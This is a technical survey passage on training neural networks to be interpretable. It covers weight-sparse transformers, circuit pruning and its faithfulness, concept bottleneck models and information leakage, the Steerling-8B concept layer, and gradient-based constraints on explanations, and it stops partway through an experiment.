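A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features of its input than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in a shared space instead of its own neuron. Suppose a vector has two entries, or channels, and has to record three features. The network can assign them three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the vector with that feature's direction and applying ReLU. If only the first feature is present, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0 and 0. Two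 channels can therefore record three features without error if the features occur one at a time. If the first two occur together, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and each reads as 0.5 instead of 1.

The first channel responds to all three features. The weights are misleading too, because any two different features are linked with a strength of −0.5 even though they are unrelated. Researchers call such links interference weights. A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on interpretability, demonstrates one in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss. Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every size, so reading only the largest weights can miss important ones. Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only 0.01.

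In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) produced superposition under controlled conditions. They trained a small model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons per layer, only eight of which could be active at a time. All 20 neurons they inspected by hand had a recognisable meaning. They then trained a dense layer with an eighth as many neurons to imitate one of these layers. Each dense neuron typically drew 80% of its activity from about 150 of the original neurons. One dense neuron combined a neuron for parts of the body with another for expressions of time.

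Limiting the number of nonzero weights should discourage superposition. Each neuron needs up to 2,000 weights to accurately read a feature spread over 2,000 channels, but only one if the feature has its own channel.

### Training with one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues used a transformer similar to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Each training step has two parts:

1. Take an ordinary AdamW step on all the weights, including those that are currently zero.
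2. In each matrix, keep a set number of entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.

If the first part produces the weights (0.90, −0.05, 0.40, 0.02) and the limit is two, the second part leaves (0.90, 0, 0.40, 0). This is projection onto the set of matrices with at most two nonzero entries, so the constraint is hard. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again only if a single step makes it large enough to displace another.

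Training starts with dense matrices, and the limit on nonzero weights falls steadily, usually over the first half of the run. Sparser models need larger steps, so the learning rate grows in proportion to 1/√L₀, where L₀ is the number of nonzero weights. Going from a dense model to one that keeps one weight in 1,000 therefore raises the learning rate about 32-fold, apart from the usual warm-up and decay. Where possible, each neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights, because neurons with fewer tend to stop responding to anything. Activations have a milder limit than weights, with a quarter allowed to be nonzero at each point in the network.

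One component, a table of 2,048 × 2,048 numbers, stays dense. It adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the current token. People can read such a table easily, and with it the sparse weights don't need to encode common pairs of tokens.

Gao and colleagues also tried a soft constraint, which penalised a smooth estimate of the number of nonzero weights. Networks trained this way had slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity. A strong penalty often set all the weights to zero, so they had to stop it from pushing the count below a minimum.

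### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code written by older GPT models, then tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the model must close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, the correct choice depends on whether a variable was defined earlier as a set or a string, because Python uses different commands to add to each.

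They describe a circuit as nodes joined by edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a block reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To find the circuit for a task, they prune the trained model:

1. Give every node an on/off switch. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data, which researchers call mean ablation.
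2. Adjust the switches by gradient descent to minimise the task loss plus a penalty on the number of nodes left on. The gradient uses a smooth curve in place of the switch's abrupt jump.
3. Keep the smallest set of nodes that reaches a target loss, normally 0.15. That corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct answer.

The weights do not change during pruning. At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model had about a sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues also tried the reverse, switching off only the circuit. The model then did very badly at the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

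### Closing a string and counting brackets

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two stages:

1. In the first layer of neurons, one neuron responds to either kind of opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later attention layer, the first neuron supplies the key and the second supplies the value. The final token therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which determines the closing mark.

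The query in the attention layer appears to be constant. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with a fixed number, the model's loss on all its training data rose by only 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they removed it. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges in total, nine of which the circuit uses. Some of these nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data, but others also respond to different things.

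Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One attention channel detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages that channel's value over all the tokens so far. A second head compares the average with a threshold. In a simplified version, the detector gives 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else. After ten tokens, a list with one open bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them.

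This mechanism should fail on long lists. After 40 tokens, two open brackets average only 0.05, which is below the threshold. Gao and colleagues found that the full model did make this mistake, closing long nested lists with a single bracket. They also caused the opposite mistake by putting an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a simple list. Dense models of similar ability were vulnerable to diluted averages too, which suggests they may count brackets in a similar way.

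Correctly predicting new mistakes is better evidence of understanding than finding a small circuit. But the explanation leaves out a lot. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the attention channels and neurons it omits have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues also removed some apparently redundant parts by hand and rescaled two nodes to compensate. They chose three circuits to interpret because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

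### Capability, readability and cost

For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but raises the pretraining loss. Widening the model improves this tradeoff, because a wider model with the same number of nonzero weights can have both smaller circuits and a lower loss.

For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with 40,000 nonzero weights has 40 per neuron on average. A 4,000 × 4,000 matrix with the same number has 10 per neuron, so each neuron is easier to trace. The larger matrix also has 16 times as many positions for those weights, so training can reach a better arrangement. More training data, by contrast, lowered the pretraining loss but generally made the circuits larger.

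Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Software that treats zeros as ordinary numbers does 1,000 multiplications for each one that involves a nonzero weight. Skipping the zeros is hard because graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion with its general-purpose units. Training also requires computing gradients for all the zero weights, because any of them might become nonzero at the next step.

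Gao and colleagues conclude that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones, which rules out training a leading model this way. They also had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still lists both problems. A note by one of the researchers, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, calls the inefficiency "terrible" but defends weight sparsity as a very straightforward way to be sure that the connections between features are sparse and free of interference.

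Sparsity does not seem to change which text a model predicts poorly. Losses on individual tokens were about as strongly correlated between sparse and dense models as between dense models with different random starting weights. The comparison gives no sign that sparsity helps or harms generalisation, but it used ordinary text rather than unfamiliar data.

### Studying existing dense models

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) names two ways around the cost: making sparse training more efficient, and extracting sparse circuits from dense models. Gao and colleagues made a first attempt at extraction using bridges, which translate between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse one. They trained a sparse model and its bridges to match an existing dense model, with a bridge before every attention layer and every layer of neurons. The loss has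 four parts:

- the sparse model's own pretraining loss;
- the error in translating each model's activations into the other's;
- the difference from the dense model's predictions when the calculation starts in the dense model and finishes in the sparse one;
- the same difference when it starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one.

A researcher can then change one readable node in the sparse model and translate the change into the dense model. Gao and colleagues tested this on a prompt containing a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They shifted the sparse model's node for quotation mark type towards "single", and the translated change greatly increased the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark. In a second test, changing a node that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

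These tests show that the sparse nodes correspond to directions in the dense model that influence the right behaviour. They do not show that the dense model performs the same steps as the sparse one.

In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each matrix W of a dense model by a product AB of two sparse matrices, instead of training a sparse model. This factorisation introduces a set of intermediate units, each connected to only a few inputs and a few outputs. They choose A and B to minimise the error on typical activations, so the approximation is most accurate where the model uses the matrix most.

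They replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices of GPT-2 Small in this way, then fine-tuned the nonzero entries. For comparison, they trained a sparse model from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, about 27 million. The decomposed model's loss was 3.44, against 3.45 for the sparse one. Decomposition and fine-tuning took 21 million tokens, while sparse training took 2.9 billion. The 21 million excludes GPT-2's original training, which nobody studying an existing model has to repeat.

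The two models' circuits were broadly comparable on two tasks. On the other two, switching off the sparse model's circuit barely reduced its performance or improved it, so the circuit was not necessary. Switching off the decomposed model's circuit reduced performance on all four tasks. But the comparison does not test extreme sparsity, because about a third of the sparse model's weights were nonzero, compared with one in 1,000 in the sparsest OpenAI models. Yan and colleagues also applied the method to a single matrix of a 27-billion-parameter model, where it needed fewer edges than competing methods.

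*Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual roles in constrained training by making sparsity the objective and the model's loss the constraint. In models of up to 7 billion parameters, this removed all but about 0.4% of attention connections while keeping the original pretraining loss. Attention connections are only part of a model, but the result suggests that at least some of the sparsity needed for readable circuits doesn't have to reduce capability.

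### Whether pruning finds the real circuit

Pruning can keep any combination of nodes that gives the right answers, even one the full model does not use, so the resulting circuit may not faithfully describe what the network computes. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori trained sparse models on simple English stories and tested how faithful their circuits were. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks, as Gao and colleagues had found, but the result on a third was mixed.

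One of these tasks was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name. Drori replaced it with a nonsense task, in which the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning still found a circuit with over 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the genuine task. The difference in size is mildly reassuring, but a method that finds a small circuit for a behaviour the model never learned can't be trusted to identify real ones.

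The circuits for sensible tasks had problems too. One attention head attended strongly to the name in the full model but equally to every token in the pruned circuit. The circuit worked only because the remaining value channels responded to almost nothing but names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One was positive for men's names in the full model but negative for women's names in the circuit.

The most serious failure involved sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". Every example used for pruning contained one man and one woman, so a circuit could predict the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. These rules give different answers when both people are men or both are women. The full model was right on 81% of these same-gender sentences, so it was not simply choosing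 the opposite gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of their circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero on the same-gender sentences.

Normalisation layers partly explain how so few nodes can reproduce a behaviour. Suppose 20 nodes each add 1 to the final vector in the direction of the correct answer, and the whole vector has length 40. After normalisation to length 1, the component in that direction is 20/40 = 0.5. If pruning keeps two of those nodes and shrinks the whole vector to length 4, the component is still 2/4 = 0.5, so the two nodes appear to have the same effect as the original 20.

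Drori's results are evidence against the pruning method, not against sparse training. A sparse model may well be easier to understand even if this method sometimes finds the wrong circuit in it. But the sixteenfold difference in circuit size was measured with the same kind of pruning, so it remains uncertain until someone repeats the comparison with a more faithful method.

The objection may also apply less strongly to the OpenAI circuits. Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, which gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, but later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful. With mean ablation, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name had about 100 nodes. The bracket-counting circuit correctly predicted mistakes in the full model, which an invented circuit would be unlikely to do.

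### Proposed repairs

One fix is to freeze the normalisation layers, so that they divide by the same number as in the full model. In the example above, the two remaining nodes would then contribute only 2/40 = 0.05. Drori found that freezing made the circuits much larger. In the larger of two models, the circuits also gave better answers about two people of the same gender, but in the smaller model the answers were worse. Freezing therefore prevents pruning from inflating the remaining nodes' contributions, but it does not guarantee a faithful circuit.

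Researchers also disagree about what should replace the activation of a node outside the circuit. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) warns that replacing it with zero or an average puts the network in an unusual state, so the circuit may reflect how the network compensates rather than how it normally works. The paper instead uses the node's activation on a slightly altered prompt with a different correct answer, such as one with the genders reversed.

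Gao and colleagues had tried a similar approach and found that it gave good scores too easily. The approach misses any part of the calculation that is the same for both prompts. In the task with sets and strings, the two prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so the method missed the part of the circuit that copies the name.

Causal scrubbing is a stricter standard. It requires that a node outside the circuit can take any value it has in ordinary use without affecting the result, and that two activations with supposedly the same meaning are interchangeable. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully meet this standard. One could also switch off random or deliberately unhelpful subsets of the outside nodes, so that pruning can't depend on one convenient combination whose effects cancel out.

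*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared equal-sized circuits that four automated methods found for 14 tasks. A standard faithfulness score could rank a circuit that behaved worse on new examples above a better one that the same method had already found. Researchers therefore need to test circuits on inputs that weren't used to find them, such as the sentences about two people of the same gender.

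### Pruned vision models

Removing weights after training takes much less compute than training a sparse model, but does not seem to give the same benefit. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% or 90% of the weights from a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet images, then trained it further to recover accuracy. For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for the smallest set of nodes that could reproduce the model's decisions about whether an image belongs to that class.

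The extraction used three fixes, prompted partly by Drori's findings. The circuits had to reproduce the model's decisions, including its mistakes, rather than the correct labels. Normalisation layers could not amplify the remaining nodes beyond the scale in the full model. Zhang compared circuits only at the same level of agreement with their models.

The circuits contained about a third as many weights as the dense model's at 70% sparsity and about a ninth as many at 90%. But they did not contain a smaller share of the nodes, which was 15.0% in the dense model and 15.6% to 15.9% in the pruned ones. They had fewer weights only because pruning had removed weights throughout the network. Pruning also did not reduce the overlap between circuits for different classes, and measures of single neurons and saliency maps showed no consistent improvement.

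Counting edges can therefore make a sparse network look simpler than it is, which is a reason for caution about the sixteenfold figure, since it also counts edges. But Drori counted nodes and found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of three tasks. Zhang suggests that training under a sparsity constraint can organise a network's calculation around the constraint, while later pruning only removes weights from a calculation that is already organised. Training the same vision transformer with sparse weights from the start would test this.

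Zhang also found evidence that carefully extracted circuits contain weights that matter to the model's predictions. After removing 70% of the weights without further training, Zhang restored only the missing weights inside one class's original circuit. This undid 93% of the damage to the model's confidence in the correct class, summed over all classes. Restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%.

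### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoid pruning by studying single weights. They set one weight to zero and record where in a body of text the model's predictions change most. A language model then proposes short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

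The first test of a rule removes the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. If the rule is good, this should restore most of the performance lost when the weight is removed everywhere. The second test removes the weight only where the rule applies, which should restore very little. A rule passes if it accounts for at least 75% of the effect in both tests and applies to no more than half of the text. The last column of the table counts only weights whose rules passed reliably across ten fresh samples of text.

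| Model | Passed on one fresh sample | Passed reliably |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training data. The sparse one had about six times as many reliably explained weights as the other. These results do not depend on finding circuits, so they support the claim that sparse training makes a network more readable even if the pruning method is flawed. The four models ranked in the same order when other language models wrote the rules, although the percentages changed considerably.

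Most nonzero weights still had no reliable explanation. The rules can test only nearby tokens, so they miss weights that respond to meaning or to distant context. They also don't explain what a weight computes, only when it matters. In the OpenAI model, a neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, several of which matter for numbers with a particular count of digits. This is more detailed than the label "detects numbers", but it does not explain how later layers use the neuron's output.

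Researchers also cannot check whether a tool has found the true features of an ordinary network, because nobody knows what those features are. Korznikov and colleagues propose their story model as a test case, because its neurons are already readable. They compared two tools for breaking a layer into features. One learned to imitate the layer's whole calculation, and its features had an average similarity of 0.71 to the model's real neurons, where 1 would be an exact match. The other learned only to reconstruct the layer's output. Its output errors were small but its features scored only 0.47, which suggests that a tool can reconstruct a layer's output accurately from largely the wrong features.

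## Training for readable activations, modules and named concepts

Sparse weights leave fewer connections to trace. Designers have also tried to make networks readable by constraining their activations, grouping their neurons into modules, routing their answers through named concepts, or penalising explanations that contradict expert knowledge. Each method trains the network towards a measurable proxy for readability, such as accuracy at predicting named concepts. A network can reach such a target without its calculation becoming any easier to follow, so the most informative experiments check something that training did not reward.

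### Softmax linear units

In an ordinary layer, a feature can spread its activity over many neurons at no cost. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, made this expensive by changing the activation function of language models trained at Anthropic. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax, a positive proportion that is largest for the largest inputs and sums to 1 over the layer:

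SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

The input vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) have the same Euclidean length. SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A feature with its own neuron therefore keeps most of its strength, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons loses three-quarters of it.

Used alone, SoLU made neurons much more readable, but each model performed only as well as an ordinary one 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalisation layer after SoLU restored performance. In models of up to 50 billion parameters, the loss then matched that of an ordinary model within 5% of the same size, and training slowed by less than 1%.

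Members of the research team judged readability by looking at passages where a neuron responded strongly, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. The share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60% in models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64 layers. The team also made progress on early layers, which they had barely understood in ordinary models. For example, they found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

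The normalisation layer that restored performance also weakens the constraint, because it enlarges the small, spread-out activations that SoLU had suppressed. The rescaling cancels the denominator of the softmax, so the network computes the same function as if each neuron applied x·eˣ before normalisation. Elhage and colleagues examined about a thousand responses of a neuron that seemed to detect "left" and "right". After normalisation, many more of its weak responses were unrelated to those words. This check was informal and not blinded, but it suggests that the model still used superposition, packing several features into shared neurons, in activations too small to notice.

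The researchers later lost confidence in their measure of readability, because a neuron's strongest responses can have one meaning while its weaker ones have several. Examining the full range of responses is a better test.

Other designs limit activity more directly. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, capped the number of active neurons in their story model. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to a few blocks of neurons and leave most of a wide layer inactive, usually to save computation, but selecting a block does not give each neuron inside it a single meaning.

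### Sparse circuits in ordinary neurons

Constrained training is harder to justify if ordinary neurons are already a good basis for tracing behaviour. Many researchers assumed they were not and used sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. It adds no constraint to the original model, but it reconstructs the activations imperfectly.

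Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They ranked neurons or features by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the highest-ranked as the circuit, and fixed the rest at their average activations. Two scores measure the result:

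- **Faithfulness:** how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remains when only the circuit operates normally.
- **Completeness:** how much remains when everything except the circuit operates normally.

Faithfulness and completeness are both measured relative to a baseline with every node fixed. For example, if the full model scores the correct verb 4 points above the incorrect one, the baseline scores them equally, and the circuit alone gives a gap of 3.8, faithfulness is 0.95. If the gap is 0.2 when the circuit is fixed, completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

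A circuit of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both scores and was as small as circuits built from autoencoder features. Earlier comparisons had made neurons look worse partly because they used a layer's output, which mixes its neurons together. Circuits built from the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from layer outputs. More accurate estimates of each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features.

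A sparse circuit is not necessarily readable. The same neuron at two positions in the sentence counts as two nodes, and the main test used only four simple sentence patterns. But Arora and colleagues also found small groups of neurons that represent intermediate steps, such as identifying a city's state before naming that state's capital, and could change the model's answer by altering them. Small circuits alone are therefore a weak reason to accept a loss of capability in training.

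### Penalties that create modules

A module is a group of neurons with many connections inside the group and few to the rest of the network. In an ordinary network, reordering the neurons in a layer changes nothing that the network computes, so a neuron's position has no meaning. In 2023 Liu, Gan and Tegmark proposed brain-inspired modular training, which gives every neuron a position in space and adds the penalty

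λ Σ |wᵢⱼ| dᵢⱼ,

where wᵢⱼ is the weight between neurons i and j and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. A weight of 0.5 over a distance of 10 costs as much as a weight of 5 over a distance of 1. Gradient descent may leave a useful neuron far from its partners, so the method also swaps neurons when this shortens the connections.

In small tasks with known structure, such as computing a formula, the resulting modules often matched parts of the task. For a language model, however, nobody knows the right division into modules in advance.

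A related approach assigns neurons to clusters beforehand and penalises only the weights between clusters. In 2024 Golechha, Cope and Schoots used such a penalty on an image classifier and found that the clusters learned different and smaller circuits for the image classes.

Modules with few connections between them do not necessarily perform separate tasks. Suppose a network must produce two numbers, A and B. One module could compute A + B and the other A − B, with no connections between them until the last layer, which recovers A as half the sum of their outputs and B as half the difference. Neither module computes A or B by itself. Switching off either module would reveal this, because both answers would be wrong, whereas only one would be wrong if each module computed a separate answer.

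### Concept bottlenecks

Designers can also choose in advance which concepts part of a network should represent. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) defines a concept bottleneck model as an encoder g, which turns the input x into predicted concepts ĉ = g(x), followed by a classifier f, which turns those concepts into the answer ŷ = f(ĉ). For a photograph of a bird, the concepts might include "red wings" and "hooked beak". Training needs labels for the concepts as well as the answer, and the loss penalises errors in both.

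If the concepts are right, a person can see why the model predicted a species. They can also correct a wrong concept by hand and rerun the classifier.

The bottleneck is an invariance constraint because the model must give the same answer for any two photographs with the same concept values. The constraint is misspecified if the concepts leave out something the task needs. Seven yes-or-no concepts have only 128 combinations, so they cannot distinguish 200 species. If two equally common species share every concept value, the model must be wrong on half of their photographs. *CLMN* (2025), which applies concept-based reasoning to language models, reports that concept bottleneck models often do worse than the original models because the concepts do not capture all the information in the data.

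### Leakage through the concepts

Most bottlenecks pass on probabilities instead of yes-or-no values, which lets extra information through. Suppose two species both have red wings. The true value of "red wings" is the same for both, so it can't distinguish them. But if the encoder outputs 0.90 for one species and 0.95 for the other, the classifier can tell them apart. The concept prediction is accurate, but the explanation "red wings" omits the difference in probability that the classifier used.

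*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this task leakage, which it defines as a predicted concept carrying more information about the answer than the true concept does. In the example, the true concept carries 0 bits and the predicted one carries 1. In inter-concept leakage, a predicted concept carries extra information about other concepts. Leakage also makes manual corrections unreliable, because replacing 0.90 with 1 erases the hidden information along with the concept's value.

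*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test for whether predicted concept values contain information that the concepts' names do not describe. The test ranks the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer. Starting with the least relevant concepts, it then trains one simple classifier on the true values and another on the predicted values. If the second classifier gives better answers, the predicted values contain this extra information.

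A low leakage score does not show that a model's answers depend on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured task leakage in four designs and found 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck, 0.098 and 0.108 for two with richer concept representations, and 0.002 for a design called ECBM. ECBM's score is so low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, which means the concepts do not explain its answers. A researcher therefore has to check both that the concepts contain no extra information and that the answer depends on them.

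One way to reduce leakage is to train the classifier on true concept values, so that it doesn't learn to use hidden information in the predicted ones. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) instead adds a penalty that pushes each part of the representation to keep only the information relevant to its own concept. A part can predict its concept correctly and still encode other information, so the penalty brings the training objective closer to the intended property.

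Measuring leakage requires estimating how much information one quantity carries about another, which is difficult when representations are large. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested their measure mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the leakage. The measure followed the expected trends, but its stability depended on the type of classifier they used for the estimate.

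Some designers recover accuracy by adding a bypass, which carries information from the input to the answer without passing through the named concepts. The model may then rely on the bypass for the hard part of the task. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that making such a model predict from its concepts alone can greatly reduce accuracy.

Labelling the concepts also takes a lot of work. *AnyBottle* (2026) avoids this by starting from the features of a sparse autoencoder and selecting a small set that reproduces the answers of an existing opaque model. A program then names each feature by testing the effect of changing it. Because the features are named last, the designer can't decide beforehand which concepts the model should use.

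### Steerling, a language model with a concept layer

In February 2026 the announcement Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) introduced a language model of 8 billion parameters with a concept layer, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens and can produce several at once. The technical report, Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes how the layer splits the transformer's final vector h into three parts:

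h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 named concepts, u is a similar sum for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learned by itself, and ε is the remainder. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active for each token. A program labelled each passage of the training text with named concepts.

The score of each possible next token is a linear function of h, so it divides exactly into contributions from k, u and ε. This would be true even if the concept vectors were random, because ε is defined as whatever remains of h after subtracting k and u. The explanation is useful only if the named concepts contribute much of the score and their labels are accurate.

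#### Capability

The table uses the benchmark scores in the technical report, which come from seven tests. The last column leaves out the two mathematics tests.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Average, all seven | Average, without mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 | 64.3 |
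| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 | 71.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 76.9 |

Steerling beat two older models on the overall average only because of the mathematics tests. Its final stage of training emphasised mathematics, and without those tests it had the lowest average. The other models were trained on different data with 2 to 16 times as much compute, so the table isn't enough to determine how much of the gap comes from the concept layer.

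Guide Labs isolated the layer's effect by training smaller models with and without it at several compute budgets. Each tenfold increase in compute reduced the loss of ordinary next-token models by 13% without the layer and 15% with it, and the loss of diffusion models by 11% without it and 15% with it. The increase in loss caused by the layer therefore did not grow with compute over the range tested. The report attributes the faster improvement with the layer to the smallest models being unusually inefficient, since the layer made up about 89% of the parameters at the smallest size and only 4% at 8 billion parameters. This is more likely than the layer eventually making models better, as extrapolating the curves would imply.

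Another experiment tested a stricter bottleneck in models of about 1 billion parameters by removing the remainder ε, which forced every prediction through the named and unnamed concepts. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, fell from about 36% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%. The model therefore relies on the remainder to bypass the concepts, and Guide Labs kept it.

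#### How much the named concepts explain

According to the technical report, concepts account for 88% of the model's predictions, but that figure includes both named and unnamed concepts, so it doesn't measure how much a person can read. The unnamed concepts are also close to a second bypass, because they are trained to match whatever the named concepts leave out.

The measure adds up the sizes of the contributions and ignores their signs. Suppose the named concepts raise a token's score by 5, the unnamed ones lower it by 5, and the remainder raises it by 1. The named and unnamed concepts together then account for 10/11, or 91%, of the total, although their contributions cancel and the final score depends only on the remainder.

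One objection to *Steerling-8B*, raised in a forum post, is that training activations to match labels could make the model look interpretable while the concepts have no effect on its decisions. The design partly answers this, because the concept vectors do contribute to the output, but it does not rule out leakage. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Its measured effect is correct, but its label is incomplete. None of the report's four measures of interpretability compares the information in predicted concepts with the information in true ones, as the leakage tests do.

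Steering is a more direct test. The researchers added a concept's vector to the model's internal activations, and another language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 for quality and for how strongly it expressed the concept.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before steering training, no intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Before steering training, concept named in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
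| Before steering training, concept vector added | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| After steering training, concept vector added | 1.25 | 1.06 |

The vectors clearly influence the text, though naming the concept in the prompt produced much better writing. Before steering training, about a third of the concepts did not respond at any strength. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to added vectors, so the later scores partly measure how well it learned to do this. They show that a concept vector can change the output, but not that the model relies on that concept when no vector is added.

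The concept layer also comes after all 32 layers of the transformer, so it can identify the topics present in the final vector but not show how the earlier layers produced them. Guide Labs accepts this limit and does not claim that the entire model is understandable.

### Constraints on explanations

Sometimes an expert cannot name every relevant concept but does know that certain inputs should not matter. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turn this knowledge into a penalty. The expert marks the irrelevant parts of each training input with a mask A, which is 1 where an input value should not matter and 0 elsewhere. The loss is

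usual classification loss + λ₁ Σ (A · ∂/∂x Σₖ log pₖ)² + λ₂‖θ‖²,

where pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. The middle term grows when a small change to a marked input would change the predictions. The constraint is soft because the expert's marks may be wrong.

Ross and colleagues' Decoy MNIST dataset adds a small grey square to a corner of each handwritten digit. The square's shade reveals the digit in the training set but is random in the test set. Without a penalty for relying on the square, a small network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% in testing, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary digits. They report that adding the penalty overcame the problem.

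In a second test, images could be classified by either their corners or their top row. Networks trained normally always learned the corner rule, but penalising reliance on the corners made them learn the top-row rule. This required marking about 5% of the training images, or only 0.2% if every training batch included marked images. When no expert is available to mark images, the method can penalise whatever the previous network relied on, train again, and let a person choose among the resulting networks.

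A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so a network could satisfy this penalty and still use the decoy. The squares in Decoy MNIST have only ten shades in training. If a network's output were flat around each shade and jumped between them, its gradient with respect to the shade would be zero on every training image, even though the shade determined its answer. Nothing suggests that the trained networks did this, but a small penalty cannot rule it out, whereas testing with random shades can, because it changes the decoy by large amounts and shows whether accuracy falls.

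Experts may also know the form of a relationship. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, constrain a network's average response to chosen inputs. The partial dependence of a network f on an input a is the average of f(a, b) over the values that the other inputs b take in the data. The method minimises

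(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × (partial dependence − known curve)².

The expert has to supply only the general form of the curve, such as a sine wave, and training can estimate its height and frequency. The researchers can also apply the constraint at evenly spaced points, including in regions with little data.

One experiment used the formula

y = 10 sin(πx₀x₁) + 20(x₂ − 0.5)² + 10x₃ + 5x₄ + noise,

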